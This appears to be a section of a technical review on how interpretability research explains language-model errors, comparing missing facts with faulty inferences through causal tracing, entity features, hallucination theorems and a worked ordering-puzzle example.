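People may feel that they understand a model better after reading an explanation without becoming much better at predicting what it will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without the model's own explanations. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Accuracy improved by up to six percentage points for some types of question and fell slightly for one.

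The study is small and used the model's own explanations rather than circuits, but it shows why people's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor test of it. A stronger study would show people a proposed cause, such as the model inserting each person directly above the last one named, and measure whether they could predict which new ordering problems the model would get wrong.

Written explanations have been more useful for fixing errors. In *FLEx*, Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026) grouped similar errors, chose representative ones, and checked that an explanation of each led the model to correct it. They then placed a short summary of the explanations before new questions. Across three benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics and counterfactual reasoning, this removed up to 83% of the errors that remained with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Like the checklist that Yoshida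 and colleagues put in their prompts, such explanations can work without identifying a cause inside the model.

Explanations of a model's internals have been less useful for repairing models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites a benchmark on which prompting and further training often changed models' behaviour more effectively than methods based on their internals. It also criticises much of the field for using simplified tasks and small models, because the results may not carry over to realistic settings.

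*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested whether a model could recognise hazardous cases. A simple classifier trained on the activations of a Qwen model separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model itself detected 65 hazards and missed 79. One method of changing the activations corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had previously detected. Another method found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing them corrected none of the misses. The model may not have used the information that the classifier found, or the changes may have been too crude to affect the relevant computation.

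## Why is a faulty inference harder to explain than a missing fact?

A faulty inference is harder to explain than a missing fact mainly because "the conclusion doesn't follow" means only that the model broke a rule of reasoning, while "the model never learned it" gives a cause. But the difference is smaller than it once seemed. Later tests have weakened two well-known accounts of how models handle facts, and most of the arguments for treating faulty inferences differently also apply to facts that a model knows but gets wrong.

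### Tracing a stored fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which looks for the activations that carry a fact. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model should continue with "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, researchers record all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
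3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activations at one token position in one layer.

The indirect effect (IE) of that position and layer is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer, o:

IE = P(o | noise, one clean state) − P(o | noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, or nearly half. At that position, MLP layers contributed much more than attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they changed the weights of one MLP layer to insert new facts, such as that the Space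 Needle is in Paris. On 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, tracing results barely predicted how well edits worked, even though successful edits had seemed to confirm where facts were stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested 652 facts that the model already knew. If an edit works by changing the place where a fact is stored, it should work best where tracing finds the largest effect. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and the tracing results explained only another 0.1%.

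Part of the reason is that the edits' average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. If an edit succeeds at nearly any layer, its success can't confirm that the fact was stored at a particular one. Tracing also placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that the standard editing methods change.

Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to locate information. Its more basic limitation for explaining errors is that it starts from facts the model recalls correctly. If the model never learned a fact, causal tracing has nothing to restore.

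### Familiar names and the default of declining

Anthropic's 2025 account of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku deals with errors more directly. In a conversation, features associated with being unable to answer are active by default. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names suppress these default features, and the model answers "Basketball". The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the familiar-name features, so the model declines to answer.

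On this account, the model invents an answer when it recognises the name but lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them made the model decline to answer. This traces a particular error to the signal that misfired, which most work on faulty inferences has not done. However, the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

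Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested two similar features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. One responds to known entities and the other to unknown ones. When the unknown-entity feature was pushed far beyond its normal range, the model declined to answer 79% of the time, up from 33%. Setting the feature to a high value within its normal range changed the rate by only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

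They then paired 148 questions about known entities, c₀, with questions about unknown ones, c₁, and copied the feature's natural values between them:

ρ = average of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

Y(c, z) is 1 if the model declines question c when the feature has the value z, and 0 otherwise. Z₀ and Z₁ are the feature's natural values on the two questions, and Δ is the normal difference in how often the model declines them, which was 27.7 points. ρ is the share of Δ that the feature's value is enough to produce. It was 0.12 for the unknown-entity feature, or about 3.4 points, and 0.05 for the known-entity feature. Neither result differed clearly from zero. A feature that can force a model to decline may therefore contribute little when the model declines normally.

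These tests don't refute the account of Haiku, because they used a different model and changed one feature at one token instead of a whole group of features. Che and Li also tested directions in the activations, which can combine information from many features. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying such a direction reproduced 89% of the difference between known and unknown entities, but removing it eliminated only 7%. The direction was therefore nearly enough to make the model decline, but the model hardly depended on it, perhaps because other components compensated.

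*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a direction in a model's activations perfectly separated fake entities from real ones, but made the model less likely to refuse and more likely to invent an answer. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model was about 99% likely to begin its answer with "Nor". A model may therefore still describe something even when its activations reliably indicate that the thing doesn't exist.

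### What the mathematics of rare facts covers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain missing facts without looking inside the model. One of their theorems concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where no pattern links one person's answer to another's. It applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Let sr be the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies:

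err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, m is 364. If 20% of 100 million training examples were about people who appeared only once, and δ were zero, at least 18% of the model's answers would be wrong.

The number of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how many never appear. *Innovation* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the result, in which a calibrated model hallucinates at roughly the rate of the "missing mass", the total probability of facts absent from its training data. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues say that most benchmarks reward guessing because they give that answer no credit.

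The theorem about rare facts doesn't cover reasoning, because it assumes that the right answers are random and independent. Whether Ana is older than Dee depends on the premises, so a model could learn a rule that works for names and orderings it has never seen. A more general theorem does apply. If each question has at least C options and exactly one is right, then:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt

Here opt is the lowest error rate that any model of a given type could achieve when separating right answers from wrong ones by the probability it assigns them. If the options are "yes", "no" and "cannot tell", and opt is 15%, the model must answer at least 20% of the questions wrongly.

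This result covers faulty inferences but explains little about them. It shows that models which can't separate valid conclusions from invalid ones will produce invalid ones, but not why they can't tell them apart. The theorem about rare facts is more informative because it connects errors to something researchers could count in the training data.

The paper's closest example to a reasoning error is counting letters. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, counted reliably. Kalai and colleagues point out that models receive words like this as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, instead of single letters. This is a plausible explanation of the error, but it is based on knowledge of how models read text, not on the theorem.

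The reward for guessing doesn't explain step 2 of the solution about Ana and Dee very well either, because "cannot tell" is the correct answer to that problem and a benchmark would give it full credit. Training that rarely rewards such answers might still make them less likely, but the theorems don't establish this.

### One subject and several premises

Causal tracing scrambles one name and restores one state. This method can miss the cause of a faulty inference because an inference combines several premises. In an earlier illustration, the model said "yes" with 90% probability when it had all three premises and 10% when any was missing. If researchers scrambled all three and restored one at a time, the probability would stay at 10% and every trace would show no effect. But removing one premise from the intact prompt would lower the probability by 80 points. Che and Li note that the opposite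 happens when several parts carry the same information.

Tracing an inference may therefore require restoring whole sets of premises or activations, and each additional item doubles the number of possible sets. This takes a lot of computation, but researchers have already located small circuits for simple logic. Che and Li also tested 147 features that help Pythia-70M, a tiny model, choose a verb that agrees with its subject. Copying the natural values of all 147 features together transferred about 95% of the difference between singular and plural.

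Facts aren't always concentrated in one place either. In Gemma, using an entity's common name instead of a rare alias, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* instead of BFP4F, raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the activations at the name in one layer recovered almost all of the gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it. So this argument supports the claim that a faulty inference takes more work to explain than a missing fact, but the difference may be small when the fact is also spread through the network.

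### Choosing what should have been there

If a model writes that Hubble went into orbit in 1992, a researcher can ask why it wrote "1992" instead of "1990". Step 2 has no single correct alternative to compare against. After "Dee is older than Cal", a correct solution could continue with "but she may be older than Ana", "which doesn't settle her place", or a list of all three possible orderings. Comparing the model's step with each of these may produce a different explanation.

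Tan and colleagues found a usable pair of wrong and right tokens for only a minority of failures, which seems to support this argument. But the share was highest on MATH, the benchmark that depends most on reasoning. Mathematical errors often come down to a digit or symbol, which can have a unique correction just as a date does. The study didn't include a benchmark of simple factual questions, so we can't tell from it whether usable pairs would have been more common for factual errors.

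Factual errors can also have several corrections. A false sentence in a biography can be rewritten in many ways, and even the theorem about birthdays assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way. The difficulty therefore depends more on whether the answer has a fixed form than on whether the error is factual or logical. For errors in free text, researchers can compare the wrong step with several resampled alternatives, but the explanation will still depend on which alternatives they choose.

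### The case that the model left out

Attribution methods can score only what is present, such as words, features and attention heads. Step 2 is wrong because it leaves out the possibility that Dee is older than Ben or Ana. No word in the prompt mentions that possibility, so no word can receive a low score for it.

Comparing versions of a model can reveal an influence that is missing from one of them. Tan and colleagues tracked a set of instruction-following failures across versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think saved during training. The model's preference for the wrong tokens steadily weakened as training continued. The largest change in attribution came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of an early training stage, when the request and the answer so far began to give less support to the wrong token. But these failures involved instructions that were in the prompt, such as a ban on commas.

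If the account of familiar names is right, a gap in a model's knowledge can show up as activity in the network, because unfamiliar names activate their own features. A network might also have features for questions that the premises leave open. If so, researchers could check whether those features were inactive or too weak in step 2. Otherwise, they would have to show that something is absent from the whole network, and a failed search is weak evidence of that.

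This argument holds up better than the previous two because researchers can ask about a fact without revealing it, but they can't ask about an omitted case without mentioning it. They can ask a model when Hubble was launched without giving away the answer. If they ask whether Dee could be 50, however, they supply the case the model left out. A correct reply would show that the model can handle the case once someone mentions it, but not why the model didn't consider it on its own.

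### Explaining one token in a long chain

Most methods that look inside the network explain one token at a time, but a long solution can go wrong gradually. Tan and colleagues leave for future work the errors that accumulate over several steps, and suggest comparing whole phrases or steps. Zhao and colleagues built their graphs from an ordinary instruction-following model rather than a reasoning model, whose searching and backtracking could obscure the computation behind a single step. They also say their method takes too much computation for routine checking.

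For many errors, this matters less than it seems. Step 3 of the solution about Ana and Dee follows from step 2, so a researcher who explains step 2 doesn't need to explain step 3 separately. Resampling also measures how a step affects everything after it. Factual errors accumulate too, since a model that recalls the wrong person can then give that person's birthplace and career.

The argument holds when no single step is decisive. If each of ten sentences raised the chance of a wrong answer by six percentage points, the chance could go from 30% to 90% without any sentence standing out. In the experiments with misleading hints, the hints' influence often built up roughly this way. Attribution graphs for the ten sentences would then show ten small effects, but not why they all made a wrong answer more likely.

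### Errors that look like sound steps

Wrong steps overlapped with correct ones in Zhao and colleagues' graphs, and classifiers trained on one task did poorly on others. The known-entity feature in Gemma seems to generalize better. It separated known from unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs with an average AUROC of 0.874.

This comparison favours facts less than it appears to. Ferrando and colleagues selected the feature because it worked for all four types of entity, and they used the same task each time. The classifier trained by Zhao and colleagues scored higher on arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.925. In their grade-school problems, wrong steps also differed from correct ones on several individual measures, with medium to large effects, so the two overlap only partly. The evidence still supports the claim that nobody has found a general sign of a faulty inference.

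But explaining a particular error doesn't require a general sign of error. A classifier trained on arithmetic was enough to find the overactive multiplication feature behind one wrong sum. We should also expect some overlap between correct and faulty computations if an error comes from a habit that usually works. For example, placing Dee just above Cal is sometimes right, and the computation could look almost the same when it is wrong.

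### Does the broken rule reveal the cause?

The last argument is that knowing which rule a model broke is not the same as knowing why. In an example from Hu and colleagues, who built the TrapQA questions, a model has to choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein fits the description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The model may still answer "Einstein". The broken rule is easy to state, since the model ignored the "not". The proposed cause is a strong association between Einstein and relativity.

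TrapQA provides good evidence that models make errors of this kind when they know the relevant facts. But the researchers describe the two competing paths as a conceptual interpretation, not something they observed inside a model. Their theory also allows an exception when the two cues often appeared together in training, because the model may have learned which one matters. Without access to the training data, it is hard to tell in advance whether the theory predicts an error.

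An explanation that names the wrong rule can also hide the cause of the error. For example, a model that appears to reason badly about a graph may have invented an edge that isn't in the graph.

Identifying an error may not explain it, for facts as well as inferences. If a model knows that Hubble was launched in 1990 but writes 1992 in the middle of a solution, "the date is wrong" doesn't explain why. The description of the error includes its cause only when the model never learned the fact. It is therefore clearer to separate what a model never learned from what it learned but failed to use. Faulty inferences are only one part of the second group.

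### The fullest explanation of step 2

Suppose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had written the solution about Ana and Dee, and every available test had succeeded. Nobody has run these tests on this problem, so the numbers are only illustrative. The explanation would be:

> The premises don't determine Dee's place. The model answered "yes" mainly because it had placed her between Ben and Cal in step 2. It placed her there partly because the premise about Dee came last. A group of features then placed her directly above Cal, the last name in the premises. The same features cause similar mistakes in other ordering problems.

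Each claim would need its own evidence, and most would leave something unexplained.

| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The premises leave Dee's place open. | A logic solver finds a counterexample. | None, if the formulas match the prompt. |
| The model drew a bad inference and did not misread a premise. | Asked to list the premises, it gives the right three. | It may still have treated "Ben is older than Dee" as given when it wrote step 2. |
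| Step 2 led to most of the wrong answers. | "Yes" follows in 90 of 100 continuations with step 2 and 30 of 100 without it. | The 30 have some other cause. |
| The position of the premise about Dee mattered. | The false ranking appears in 70% of solutions when the premise comes last and 25% when it comes first. | Position doesn't explain the 25%. |
| A group of features placed Dee above Cal. | An attribution graph links them to the word "between". | The graph doesn't explain the attention patterns or the error nodes. |
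| The model relied on those features. | Copying their natural values between problems changes the ranking in both directions. | Other features or positions may do the same work. |
| The features cause similar mistakes. | With the rest of the network's activations replaced, they reproduce the model's errors on new problems. | The tests described earlier covered answers of one token, not written reasoning. |

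Testing the first four claims requires only the prompt and the model's output, so a researcher could do it now on any model that allows repeated sampling from a partial solution. Testing the other three requires access to the network and much more work.

The explanation also omits where the features came from. Saved versions of a model could show when in training the habit appeared, but not which examples caused it. A reasonable guess is that puzzles with complete rankings did, and testing that would require training a model without them.

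The largest gap is why the model didn't consider that Dee might be older than Ben or Ana. To investigate this, researchers could collect ordering problems whose premises don't settle the order and that the model answers correctly only some of the time. They could then copy activations from successful attempts into failed ones, just before the false ranking appears. If the model then wrote "Dee may be older or younger", those activations would contain at least part of what was missing. If nothing changed, the missing part might be at another position, spread over several layers, or absent from the model altogether.
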